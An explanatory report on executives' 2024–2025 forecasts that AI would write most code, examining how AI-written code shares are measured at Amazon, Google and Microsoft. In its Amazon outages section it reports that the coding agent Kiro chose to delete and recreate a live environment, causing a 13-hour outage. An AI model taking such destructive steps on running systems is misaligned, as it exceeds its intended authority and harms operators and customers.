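# AI executives' 2024–2025 predictions that AI would soon write most code

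## What was predicted, and how a share of code is counted

In 2024 and 2025, the heads of several AI laboratories and large technology companies predicted that AI would soon write most computer code, or would do the work of the engineers who write it. Some named dates only months away. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, projected 17% growth in software development between 2023 and 2033. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) cited this projection alongside the predictions.

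The main claims follow in date order. The deadline is the latest date by which a forecast, taken literally, should have come true.

- 12 February 2024: Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, says his industry's job is to make computers that nobody has to program. No deadline.
- June 2024: Matt Garman, the new head of Amazon's cloud business, says it is possible that most developers will not be coding in 24 months, "or some amount of time". Deadline: June 2026, going by the 24 months alone.
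- December 2024: Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, says it will hire no more software engineers in 2025. Deadline: the end of 2025.
- January 2025: Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, says that Meta and others will "probably in 2025" have an AI that can serve as a mid-level engineer. Deadline: the end of 2025.
- 10 March 2025: Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI laboratory Anthropic, says AI will write 90% of code in three to six months and may write essentially all of it in twelve. Deadlines: 10 September 2025 and 10 March 2026.

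Amodei's words come from a full transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Zuckerberg and Benioff spoke on podcasts. Nolan (2025) reported Zuckerberg's remarks in *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks*, and Martin (2024) reported Benioff's in *Salesforce Will Hire No More Software Engineers in 2025, Says Marc Benioff*. Business Insider obtained a recording of Garman speaking to his staff, and Shibu (2024) quoted it that August in *Amazon Cloud CEO Predicts a Future Where Most Software Engineers Don’t Code*.

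Arvind Krishna, who runs IBM, responded to Amodei's number within a day, telling a conference audience that 20–30% was more realistic, as Fore reported. That spring Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, predicted that the share would reach 95% within five years, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

### How software gets made

A programmer writes instructions in a programming language, saves them as text files, and runs tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should. She saves her edits as a commit, a bundle of changes with a short description and an author's name. A colleague reviews the change, asks for corrections and approves it. The change then enters the shared codebase, a step called the merge. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research,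 treats code as merged when it enters a codebase that other employees might use or that the company might deploy.

Engineers write plenty of useful code for one-off tasks, such as renaming a thousand files or drawing one chart from one experiment, then run it and forget it. This code isn't reviewed and often doesn't appear in the shared records, which affects the percentages a good deal.

Programmers had autocomplete long before they had language models. Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (2022) explains that older editors completed words using fixed rules about the structure of the code. Language models made the suggestions longer and more complex. Autocomplete was the first coding use of language models because programmers already knew how to use it, existing code supplied the training data, and a company could roughly measure the effect by counting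 characters, as Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) pointed out in *AI in software engineering at Google*. The suggestions stayed short. The average accepted suggestion at Google in March 2025 was 62 characters, about one line, according to Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026) in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*.

Programmers also began copying code from chatbots. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company's work had changed, describes staff doing this between 2023 and 2025, asking for a short snippet and pasting the answer into a text editor. A coding agent, given a goal, edits the files itself, runs the code and the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. In June 2024, the month of Garman's talk, Chandra and Tabachnyk saw only "initial evidence of feasibility" for automating the whole path from diagnosing a problem to merging the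 fix. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025, the month before Amodei spoke.

The meaning of "written by AI" was changing while executives were making these predictions. With autocomplete, a person decides what to write and the software finishes the line, whereas with an agent, the person may type only the request. A company could therefore publish the same percentage two years in a row even though its programmers were working quite differently.

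### Share, ability and headcount

The predictions are about three different things: the share of code that AI writes, the ability of AI to do an engineer's work, and the number of engineers a company employs. Newspapers tended to conflate them, but any one can change without the others changing.

Amodei predicted the share of code that AI would write, and in the same answer he treated employment as a separate question. He said a human programmer would still have to specify the overall app and its conditions, make the design decisions, fit the new code to other people's, and judge whether the design was secure. As long as programmers still had such tasks, he expected AI to make them more productive. He also thought AI would eventually take over these tasks, which he called "all those little islands", but he gave no date.

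Zuckerberg's claim is about what AI would be able to do. He added that the AI engineer would at first be "really expensive to run", so Meta could have had one by December 2025 and still have taken very little of its code from it. Later that month, on an earnings call, he said he expected 2025 to be the year when it "becomes possible to build" such an agent, according to Fortune (2025), which is easier than having one at work.

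Benioff's claim is about headcount, and he gave a 30% rise in productivity as the reason. That gain does not imply that AI wrote any particular share of the code. A hiring freeze also does not prove that AI is doing the work, since companies stop hiring for many reasons.

Garman's remark is hard to compare with the others because he was describing how developers would spend their time, which makes it a claim about a share of people rather than a share of code. The share of people who use AI is far higher than the share of code it writes. Google's DORA research group surveyed about 5,000 technology professionals in 2025 and found that 90% used AI in their jobs, Egypt Independent reported. That figure matches the one in Amodei's forecast but has no bearing on it, because a developer who asks a chatbot one question a week counts toward the 90%.

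Huang's remark fits none of these headings. He was on stage in Dubai with Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, on Monday 12 February, according to The HR Observer's *Jensen Huang on AI* (2024). He said people on such stages had been telling everyone for ten or fifteen years that children must learn to program, and that he held almost the opposite view. In NVIDIA's account, the aim was computing technology "that nobody has to program", with human language as the programming language. TechSpot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's message to kids* took this to mean that programming was no longer worth learning, and that people would do better with biology, education, manufacturing or farming.

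His next sentence, that "everybody in the world is now a programmer", was in the present tense and made a different point, that many more people can direct computers. Fifteen months later, in a conversation that the Milken Institute (2025) transcribed, he said that about 30 million people could really program, and that people would lose their jobs to somebody who uses AI, not to an AI. "It is our job" states an ambition for an industry, with no date or quantity, so nothing could show it to be false.

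### Forecast, target and report

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, a target is what a company wants its staff to achieve, and a report is what somebody has already measured. Pichai (2024), who heads Google, was reporting when he told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Meta's internal goal for late 2025, that 55% of code changes in certain groups should involve an agent, was a target, and TechSpot described it as one. Benioff's hiring freeze falls between a forecast and a target, because he was predicting a decision he would make himself.

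Targets can also inflate the reported share. Staff who know that management wants agent-assisted changes have a reason to use the agent whether or not it helps. Redwood Research raised a related concern about Anthropic, where engineers may rely on AI partly to learn how to use it and partly to test the company's own product. Either habit raises the share without raising output by much.

Amodei said "I think we'll be there" about the 90% but only "we may be" about essentially all code, which is a much weaker claim. A photo caption in Fore's article left out the second hedge and reported him as saying that AI would be writing all code in a year's time.

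### Ways of counting

A share needs a numerator and a denominator, and companies have chosen both in at least five ways.

Counting characters suits autocomplete because the editor records each suggestion that a programmer accepts. The company divides the accepted characters by all the characters that went into the editor, and the result depends heavily on whether that total includes pasted text. For the same four weeks of March 2025, Tabachnyk and colleagues give Google's share as 28.7% with pasted text in the denominator and 70.6% without it. Programmers may also delete accepted text before they merge their code. Span's *What is the definition of Accepted AI lines* (2026), a help page for customers who track their engineers' use of AI, explains that accepted AI lines can exceed 100% of merged lines because the software counts accepted lines during drafting and merged lines at the end. A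 programmer who accepts 500 lines, deletes 300 and merges the other 200 scores 250%.

Counting merged lines comes closer to what most people imagine. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, uses a similar measure, dividing the AI-generated lines in commits by all the lines in commits. The difficulty is tracing each line back to the AI session that produced it. Anthropic acknowledges that its tracing has gaps, and that the lines it cannot attribute to its AI include auto-generated files that no human wrote. Subtracting the AI share from 100% therefore does not give the human share. Lines also differ in value. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives as one possible explanation for high line counts that AI code may be more than twice as wordy as human code for the same function.

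Some teams count commits instead. Coding agents can add a line to a commit that names the AI as co-author, and the team divides the number of marked commits by the total. barazany.dev's *How We Measured 65% AI-Written Code* describes a trial of this method with 30 to 40 engineers. Some of them worked entirely with the agent but committed by hand and left out the mark, so the author treats 65% as a minimum. It is a minimum for the share of commits involving AI, not for the share of code AI wrote, because a marked commit may contain plenty of human work and a one-word fix counts as much as a new feature.

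AI-assisted code is the loosest category. GitKraken's *AI-Assisted Percentage* describes how one commercial product measures it. A commit made directly to the codebase counts as AI-assisted if the developer's AI tool shows any activity, even a single prompt, within 60 minutes before or after it, by default. The product then weights the result by lines changed. If a developer asks an AI what an error message means and then writes and commits 300 lines unaided within the hour, all 300 count as AI-assisted.

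Finally, a company can ask its employees to estimate the share. Estimates are often the only way to include one-off code, because it isn't saved in any shared record. They are also the hardest figures to check, since two colleagues may have different code in mind when they answer.

### One team, several true percentages

Suppose that in one month a team merges 10,000 lines of code, of which AI wrote 6,000. The team also runs 20,000 lines of one-off code, of which AI wrote 19,000. It makes 40 commits, and AI played some part in 36.

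| What the team counts | AI | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines | 6,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| One-off lines | 19,000 | 20,000 | 95% |
| All lines | 25,000 | 30,000 | 83% |
| Commits with any AI involvement | 36 | 40 | 90% |

The team's manager could truthfully announce 60%, 83% or "90% AI-assisted". She could also raise the 83% figure without improving the product. If the team wrote twice as much one-off code, with the same split between AI and human lines, AI's share of all lines would rise to 88% (44,000 of 50,000), but the merged code would not change.

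Reaching 90% of merged code is harder, and a team could do it in more than one way. Its people could keep writing 4,000 lines while AI's output rises from 6,000 to 36,000, which would quadruple the merged total. Or the total could stay at 10,000 while the human part falls to 1,000. In the second case, AI has taken over three quarters of the code people used to write, but it is impossible to tell from the share alone whether they spend the time saved on design and review or whether the company now employs fewer of them.

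In practice, AI's share of merged code can differ from its share of all code. In 2026 Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80% of merged lines, alongside its leaders' estimate of 90% or more when scripts and experiments are included.

In his March 2025 prediction, Amodei referred only to "the code", without saying whose. To test the prediction, Redwood Research had to decide which code he meant, and it chose Anthropic's own rather than all professional software because that was the more charitable reading. It counted code of the kind that human employees write or might have written, probably as measured by what they commit to shared repositories. This included code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, but not the text that models produce during their own training.

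## Amazon in June 2024: most developers may not be coding in 24 months

Matt Garman took over Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, on 3 June 2024, after nearly two decades there. Soon afterwards he made his forecast to staff in a "fireside chat", which leaked that August.

Garman hedged both the timing and the outcome. He spoke of "24 months from now, or some amount of time", said he couldn't predict exactly when, and said "it's possible that most developers are not coding" by then. Taken literally, his statement made no firm prediction for June 2026 or any other date. But 24 months was the only number he gave, and an interviewer held him to it two years later.

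Headline writers dropped both of Garman's hedges. Al-Sibai's headline in Futurism had Garman saying that human developers would soon be "a Thing of the Past", and the German outlet heise titled its article *AWS boss: Many programmers will soon have to change jobs because of AI*. Garman had said neither. Both articles quoted his hedged sentence further down, and heise described his tone as optimistic.

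### What "not coding" meant

Garman called coding "just kind of like the language that we talk to computers", and said the real skill was to innovate and build something users would find interesting. He said developers would spend more of their time deciding what to build and less of it writing code, so they would have to get "more in tune with what our customers need". An AWS spokesperson told Business Insider that his remarks weren't a warning, and that he meant developers would "accomplish more than they do today".

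None of this implies that there will be fewer developers. Al-Sibai linked the speech to hundreds of AWS job cuts that April, but according to Shibu those cuts were in sales, marketing and global services.

Amazon's developers had reported spending 70% of their time on tedious, repetitive tasks rather than coding, according to Digiday. If that is right, coding took up at most 30% of their working time even before agents arrived. Garman's forecast therefore predicts a change only if it means that most developers would write little or no code.

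### The 4,500 developer-years

Amazon had evidence that AI could take over some programming work, and its CEO, Andy Jassy, presented it that same August. The company was moving its programs from versions 8 and 11 of the Java language to version 17, an upgrade that often requires many small changes before a program will run properly. On an earnings call quoted by Cloud Wars, Jassy said Amazon had used its AI assistant, Amazon Q, to move over 30,000 applications in a few months. He put the saving at $260 million and 4,500 developer-years.

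A developer-year is the work one developer does in a year. In a later statement, which Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, Jassy gave the main ingredient of the sum: an upgrade typically took 50 developer-days by hand and now took "just a few hours". The calculation presumably runs like this:

developer-years saved = applications × (days by hand − days with AI) ÷ working days in a year

If each of 30,000 applications took 50 days without AI and almost no time with it, the saving would be 6,000 developer-years, at 250 working days a year. Amazon's figure of 4,500 is lower and implies a saving of 37.5 days per application. Perhaps many of the applications were small, or Amazon's estimate was cautious. Either way, the published numbers are roughly consistent.

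Jassy's estimate rests on a weak comparison. He measured the saving against what the work "would have otherwise cost", and AWS specified that this meant manual upgrades, describing the 4,500 years as work for over a thousand developers. A thousand people would have needed four and a half years each, and Amazon probably would not have assigned them to the job for so long. More likely, it would have upgraded fewer programs or upgraded them more slowly, in which case nobody would have done much of that work. Jassy also compared developer-days with plain hours, so it is unclear whether the few hours include the time people spent checking the result. Developers did check the generated changes, shipping 79% as they stood and altering the rest.

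The $260 million is a separate saving from the 4,500 developer-years, although Jassy presented the two together. AWS attributed it to the upgraded programs running more efficiently. It cannot be the wages for those developer-years, which would come to $900 million at $200,000 a year.

Even if the true figure were much lower, it would still be a large saving on work that developers dislike. But it gives only narrow support to Garman's forecast. An upgraded program should do what the old one did, so the AI's changes can be checked against the old program, whereas most new software has no such ready-made standard.

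### Junior staff and a "silly metric"

By August 2025, other executives were publishing figures for how much of their companies' code AI wrote. Garman called bragging about the number of AI-generated lines a "silly metric", according to The Stack. He said instead that 80% of AWS's developers used AI somewhere in their work, for tests, documentation or code. His view of the job had barely changed since 2024. He expected developers to break problems down, hand the coding to agents and review the results, rather than write Java themselves.

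He was much blunter about jobs. On Matthew Berman's podcast that month, he described meeting business leaders who thought AI could replace all their junior people (Shibu, 2025). Willison (2025) quoted his reply to them as "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." He argued that junior staff cost the least and had taken to AI tools most readily, and that a company that stopped hiring them would find in ten years that nobody had learned anything. He repeated the argument to WIRED that December (Fortune, 2025).

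This view is compatible with expecting most developers to stop coding, since a junior developer can direct agents too. It is less clear whether Amazon's staffing fits the view. By June 2026, the company had cut roughly 30,000 corporate jobs since the previous October and was hiring 11,000 interns and new graduates, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. Neither figure counts developers separately. Jassy had written that AI would reduce the total corporate workforce.

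### Targets, leaderboards and outages

Amazon released its own coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025. Its leaders then set a goal for 80% of developers to use it every week and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. In 2026 Amazon also let its staff use two rival agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Some developers had complained that they were selling Claude Code to customers without being allowed to use it at work. A spokesperson said that teams still primarily used Kiro and that 83% of engineers used it, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*.

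The pressure to use AI distorted some of the figures. Employees reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb Kirorank, an internal leaderboard that ranked them by how many tokens (words or pieces of words) their agents processed. Amazon shut the leaderboard down in May 2026, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Garman told Platformer that the company had measured the wrong thing and had switched to measuring "some other outputs". We can't tell from this how many of the 83% were using Kiro needlessly.

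Two different sets of failures followed the push. In December 2025 engineers let Kiro make changes to a live system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", Sherwood News reported. The outage lasted about 13 hours but affected only a tool that shows customers their cloud costs, in one region of mainland China. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, meaning an engineer's account with the wrong permissions, according to Geo News' *Behind Amazon's service outages*. Both accounts can be true, because an agent can take a destructive step that it should not have had permission to take. The fault lay in an action on a running system, so it is poor evidence about the quality of Kiro's code.

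The second set involved Amazon's shopping business. In March 2026 its managers called engineers to a meeting about a "trend of incidents", and a briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). That month the website and app had failed for nearly six hours. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment", which leaves open whether AI had written the code. The Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* adds that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon called the review "part of normal business".

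Amazon responded to both with more human checking. After the December outage, it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It has since looked for ways to check agents by machine as well. On 1 December 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, a service that uses mathematical proof to verify rules about what an agent may do (Furrier, 2026, *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*).

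### June 2026

When the 24 months ended, Casey Newton of Platformer asked Garman how close Amazon was to a world in which most developers don't code. "Close," he said. "I think we probably didn't exactly hit it." Whether the prediction came true depends on how strictly one reads "not coding."

On the looser reading, most developers now type little code. Garman said that most of Amazon's engineers no longer wrote lines of Java and tracked down the errors when they didn't compile, which had been a prized skill two years earlier. Teams that had reorganised around AI spent the smallest part of their time on coding. They spent more time thinking about the product, and also more time "babysitting deployments" because the systems for releasing new code hadn't caught up.

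Garman sells these tools, but people with less reason to promote them describe a similar change. In 2025 many Amazon engineers were already spending more time reviewing and validating AI's code, according to TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*. A developer called Dina told the Guardian that her job was to write code when she joined Amazon two years before, and was now mostly fixing what AI broke. Bansal (2026), in *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, quotes her as saying that she and many colleagues don't feel AI makes them "that much faster". She agrees with Garman that the work has changed, but not that it has improved. Correcting bad code by hand is also still coding, at least some of the time.

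The looser reading therefore probably came true at Amazon, on time or nearly so. The evidence for this is testimony, since Amazon's usage figures show only how many engineers open the tool. Surveys of developers elsewhere have the same limitation. If Garman meant most developers in the world, what happened at Amazon can't show whether he was right.

The strict reading requires most developers to have stopped writing code altogether, which had not happened. Garman said that some types of code were still written mostly by people. He added that this depended more on the type of job than on the person, which suggests that the same developer might leave one task to an agent and do another by hand.

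A memo that Amazon sent its engineers on 27 October 2026, four months after the deadline, also suggests that not all of them had stopped coding by hand. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) told them that AI would be at the centre of software engineering, and urged anyone who hadn't yet brought it into their daily work to do so as soon as possible. In another passage, quoted by Osmonbekov, he told engineers that if AI didn't help with their work, this was "a finding, not a failing", and that they should document why. He also called counts of tokens and code changes "deeply flawed", though he said they still correlated well with results.

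The other half of Garman's 2024 forecast, that developers would get closer to their customers, has had a more mixed result. According to Sina's *重磅｜亚马逊更新工程师标准，AI领导力也要升级* (2026), Amazon acknowledged in the October memo that some engineers and managers had moved further from customers and products as the organisation grew. Amazon wanted to reverse this, partly because engineers who stayed close to the product were getting more out of agents.

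One Amazon team has met even the strict standard for a whole product. On 11 November 2026 AWS released an emulator, a program that imitates AWS's services on a developer's own machine for testing software without the real cloud. According to Goldberg (2026), in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, agents wrote all of the code and the team reviewed none of it. Goldberg had asked Kiro to write tests, adjust them until the real AWS passed, and then build an imitation that passed the same tests. Kiro produced a passable copy of one service in 15 minutes and versions of the rest over a weekend. Making the result fit for customers still took "serious engineering effort", most of it on guardrails for the agents.

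As with the Java upgrades, the agents had a finished original to copy, and a test failed wherever their copy differed from it. In June, Garman had said Amazon was "a really long way away" from having an AI write S3, its main storage service, on request. In that example, the AI would have no original to copy or test against.

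## Google and Microsoft's published shares and the forecast of 95% by 2030

Amazon counted how many of its developers used AI, whereas Google told investors and customers how much of its code AI wrote. Google's figure rose from just over 25% in October 2024 to 75% in April 2026. Google was reporting its current share, but Kevin Scott of Microsoft forecast that AI would write 95% of code within five years. Google's figures are the obvious comparison for his forecast.

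The wording of the announcements changed almost every time. Shibu (2024) quoted the first in *Google's CEO Says AI Is Now Responsible for 25%*. The second and third appear in the transcripts *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025) and *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), published by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Computer Weekly quoted the fourth. Kanchwala (2026) reported the fifth, which Pichai made at a Google conference for cloud customers, in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*.

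| Date | Speaker | Share | What it was a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2024 | Sundar Pichai, chief executive | more than 25% | "all new code", "generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers" |
| 24 April 2025 | Pichai | "well over 30%" | code "that's checked in" and "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" |
| October 2025 | Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief | "nearly half" | "all code generated by AI" |
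| February 2026 | Ashkenazi | about 50% | "our code", "written by coding agents", then reviewed by engineers |
| 22 April 2026 | Pichai | 75% | "all new code", "AI-generated and approved by engineers" |

In April 2025, Pichai was answering an analyst's question off the cuff and seems to have been updating the October figure in looser words. Taken literally, his wording describes AI-assisted code, because a checked-in (merged) change would count in full if its author had accepted a single suggestion. He probably didn't mean that. Autocomplete was already supplying more than a quarter of the characters at Google, which means that far more than 30% of changes must have contained an accepted suggestion.

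The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* focused more on the phrase about engineers reviewing the code than on the 25%. It pointed out that Google, despite its very thorough automated testing, still would not release AI-written code without a human check. But Google engineers also review their colleagues' code, so the phrase doesn't set AI-written code apart by much. The phrase means that the figure excludes suggestions engineers rejected, but it doesn't show how closely they read the rest or how much of it they rewrote. Approval also came to cover more code at once. In 2024 an engineer mostly accepted about a line at a time, and by 2026 she might approve a whole change made by an agent.

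### How Google counts characters

Google has published a method for counting autocompleted code. Chandra and Tabachnyk described one version in June 2024, and Tabachnyk and colleagues gave a fuller one in 2026.

1. The editor records every character that a programmer types by hand.
2. When she accepts an AI suggestion, the editor records its characters as AI's. Suggestions that she rejects or ignores add nothing.
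3. The editor also records the text she pastes, except for whole files and pastes of 1,000 characters or more.
4. Google divides the accepted characters by the total of all three kinds.

AI share of code = accepted ÷ (typed + pasted + accepted)

The 2024 version left pasted text out of the total, and on that basis Chandra and Tabachnyk reported that AI completed 50% of characters. Less than five months later, Pichai told investors the share was "more than a quarter". His figure was presumably lower because his total included pasted text, not because AI's share had fallen, although Google has not confirmed this.

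Pasted text makes a large difference because it accounted for more than half of the characters entered in the editor. In March 2025, accepted suggestions made up 28.7% of characters at Google with pastes included and 70.6% without them. Of every 100 characters, then, about 29 were accepted suggestions. If those 29 were 70.6% of the characters that weren't pasted, typed and accepted characters together came to about 41, so people typed about 12 and pasted about 59.

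Before agents had made much difference at Google, programmers there were typing only about one character in eight by hand. Neither percentage reflects this very well. The lower one counts all pasted text as not written by AI, including anything a programmer had copied from a chatbot, and the higher one leaves out more than half of the text. Pichai didn't choose the more flattering number, since he could have announced 70% in spring 2025.

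His "well over 30%" in April is a little higher than the 28.7% for March, perhaps because the March figure covers autocomplete alone. Google had other AI tools in its editor by then. One adapted pasted code to its new surroundings and already accounted for about 2% of code in 2024, according to Chandra and Tabachnyk. Another, Transform Code, let programmers select code and describe the edit they wanted.

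The share also depends on how well the editor works. Tabachnyk and colleagues raised it by a relative 41% by reusing earlier suggestions as the programmer typed, so that suggestions appeared sooner and changed less between keystrokes. This improved the tool, but it doesn't mean that AI had become 41% better at programming.

Google's researchers treat the share as a "proxy" for productivity and measure output per engineer separately. They compared about 36,000 developers who began using Transform Code during 2024 with about 18,000 who didn't, and estimated that the tool raised the number of changes a developer submitted each month by 17.5%. They did not assign the tool at random, so its users may have differed from the other developers in ways they couldn't adjust for. The effect was largest in the first two months. Even at face value, the increase is much smaller than the headline shares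 might suggest.

### Why the later figures may not be comparable

Google's published method doesn't clearly cover coding agents. An agent edits files directly, so the programmer neither types the code nor accepts a suggestion in the editor. Google could treat everything the agent writes as one long accepted suggestion, or it could count merged lines instead of characters in the editor. It has not said which it does, or whether it switched between 2024 and 2026. Tabachnyk and colleagues left agents out because agents hadn't been in use at large companies for long enough.

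The March 2025 numbers suggest that something did change. If autocomplete had replaced every character that people still typed, and they had kept pasting the same amount, AI's share would have been 41%. That October, Google reported a share of nearly half. For the share to be that high, programmers had to paste less, AI had to produce text beyond what people used to type, or Google had to define AI's code more broadly.

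A wider definition seems likely, because by February 2026 Ashkenazi was attributing the 50% to "coding agents", although she may have meant AI tools in general. A month earlier, Roo Code's *Over Half of Google's Production Code Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) quoted Paige Bailey of Google as saying that AI generated over 50% of the code that engineers checked in each week, that passed review and that nobody rolled back (undid after the merge, usually because it caused a problem). If Google really measures this, the test is stricter than counting accepted characters, because it excludes text that a programmer accepts and then deletes. Roo Code sells a coding tool and so benefits from a high figure, but the description is Bailey's own.

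Some AI-written code at Google comes from outside tools. TechSpot reported in April 2026 that some teams at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, could use Anthropic's Claude Code. It is unknown whether the code they write with it counts towards the 75%.

Agents also change the kind of code being counted. Pichai called the new way of working "truly agentic", and TechSpot's examples of it were migrations and large-scale refactoring, which means reorganising existing code without changing what it does. Such jobs touch a great many lines. A team might merge 10,000 lines in a month, 30% of them written by AI, and then have an agent rewrite another 18,000 in a migration. AI's share would rise to 75% (21,000 of 28,000), though the team was writing new features exactly as before. Nobody outside Google knows how much of its reported 75% comes from such work.

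The series may therefore mix growth in AI's role with changes in measurement, so the rise from 25% to 75% is not necessarily a tripling of the same quantity. AI's role clearly did grow a great deal. Google Research put the share of code added by autocomplete at 2.6% in 2022, and that share had risen about tenfold by March 2025, with agents contributing very little.

### "Meaningless"

Google's latest published share of AI-generated code is from April 2026. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still cited it on 21 October. The next day, Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026) reported that Pichai no longer thought the measure was relevant.

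The host of the Big Technology Podcast asked Pichai to update Google's old 25% figure. *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that he called the number "like meaningless" because AI now deeply influenced "every part of code we now touch". Garman had called such counts silly fourteen months earlier, when Google was still publishing them.

Pichai said that AI *influences* all of Google's code, not that it writes all of it. The share of code that is AI-assisted probably is close to 100%, so it is no longer of much interest. It would still be useful to know if the share of merged lines that AI wrote had risen from 75% to 85% since April.

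Pichai offered a different measure, rollbacks, which he said had fallen by a third in the four weeks since Google launched its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon. He took this as a sign that people were writing code more productively and better. Rollbacks are worth tracking because they give some indication of whether the code works. But four weeks is a short time for faults to appear, and rollbacks could also have fallen because engineers were working on different things. Without the number of changes in each period, outsiders can't check this figure any better than the old one.

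### How the press turned reports into forecasts

Journalists often reported Pichai's announcements about the present as news about the future. The day after the first announcement, McKenna (2024) added to the headline of *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* that Pichai "says it's just the start". A reader would reasonably take that as a prediction of much higher shares.

The same headline dropped the word "new", and Ashkenazi made a similar mistake when she spoke of "all code". This matters because Google has been accumulating code for over two decades, and people wrote nearly all of the older part. If a company's codebase grows by 10% in a year and AI writes a quarter of the addition, AI has written about 2% of the resulting total.

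In February 2026 Computer Weekly inferred a forecast about jobs from Google's share of AI-written code. Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, had said that agents helped engineers do more "with the current footprint". The article presented this as suggesting that Alphabet did not need to expand its software developer workforce. That is a reasonable guess at what she meant, but she hadn't said how many developers Google would hire. Kanchwala similarly took the 75% figure as a sign of AI's potential to redefine engineering roles.

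Other retellings misstated what the figure measured. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) reported Pichai's "well over 30%" as the share of *employees* who accepted AI's suggestions. The true share of employees must have been far higher, since about two thirds of the developers in Google's own study of Transform Code had adopted that one tool by the end of 2024.

### Microsoft's 20–30% and Scott's 95%

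Microsoft has been less precise than Google about its current share of AI-written code but bolder in its forecast. In April 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the share at maybe 20% to 30% while on stage with Zuckerberg, who replied with a forecast for Meta. Krishna had given the same range a month earlier, but as a realistic prediction rather than a current figure.

Nadella said the figure applied to some of Microsoft's projects and that results varied by programming language, with more progress in Python than in C++. He did not explain how Microsoft counted. His range is therefore hard to compare with Google's "well over 30%" of the same month, which covered the whole company. If Microsoft's other projects used AI less, its overall share would have been lower than the share in the projects he described. A year later, TechSpot still used Nadella's range as the Microsoft figure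 when comparing it with Google's 75%.

Around the time of Nadella's remark, Scott predicted that AI would generate 95% of code within five years, or by spring 2030. He added that this would not mean AI was doing the software engineer's job, because the more important part of authorship would remain human. In other words, people would still decide what the software should do and how it should be designed.

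This caveat makes the forecast easier to fulfil. Like Amodei, Scott was predicting who would produce the text of the code, not who would do the thinking behind it. If a developer spends three days working out a design and then has an agent write all 2,000 lines of it, none of those lines count towards the 5% written by humans.

Scott did not specify whose code he meant, and whether his forecast comes true could depend on that. AI may well write more than 95% of the code merged at a large technology company years before it does at banks and hospitals. AI's share could rise much faster if the count includes all code that anyone runs, because people who never learned to program have AI write nearly all of their one-off scripts.

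### A straight line through four figures

Scott's forecast of 95% by 2030 looks cautious compared with Google's growth. Google went from 25% to 75% in 18 months, or about 2.8 percentage points a month. At that pace it would reach 95% around the end of November 2026, more than three years before Scott's deadline. It would also pass 100% early in 2027, which is one sign that a straight-line projection is a poor guide.

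The answer also depends enormously on which of the four figures one uses.

| Basis for the projection | Google reaches 95% |
|---|---|
| Line through October 2024 and April 2025 (25% to 30%) | October 2031 |
| Line through October 2024 and April 2026 (25% to 75%) | November 2026 |
| Line through October 2025 and April 2026 (50% to 75%) | September 2026 |
| The human part keeps shrinking by two thirds every 18 months | June 2028 |

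A straight-line projection of Google's published shares in spring 2025, when Scott spoke, would have had Google reaching 95% more than a year after his deadline, while one made a year later would have had it reaching 95% within months. The projections differ because the four published figures don't lie on a straight line. They rise by about 5, then 20, then 25 percentage points, and the first two are inexact, since Pichai said only "more than" a quarter and "well over" 30%.

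The last row of the table assumes that each further increase gets harder as less human code remains, as often happens when a share nears its limit. This is also a guess, because the last few per cent might be the hardest code, such as parts where a mistake would do serious damage, or might just be written by engineers who haven't changed their habits but would quickly do so if told to. All four projections also depend on Google having measured the same thing each time, which is doubtful for the reasons given above.

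Even a reliable projection for Google would be a poor guide to other companies. Google builds its own models, has strong commercial reasons to use them, and has unusually good automated tests to catch an agent's mistakes. The Pragmatic Engineer wrote in 2024 that it was safe to assume Google was ahead of its competitors in building AI into its engineering. If so, Google's 75% is closer to an upper bound on what most companies had reached by April 2026 than to a typical value. EconoTimes pointed out that nobody had measured the industry-wide share.

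Two of the projected dates had passed by December 2026. It is unclear whether Google had reached 95% by then, because Pichai had stopped reporting the company's share of AI-written code.

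## Meta's claim that AI would be a mid-level engineer in 2025

Mark Zuckerberg made four forecasts about AI and programming in the first four months of 2025. The first two were about what AI would be able to do, and the other two about how much of the work it would do. News reports often merged them into a prediction that AI would soon replace Meta's engineers, though he did not predict that in any of the four.

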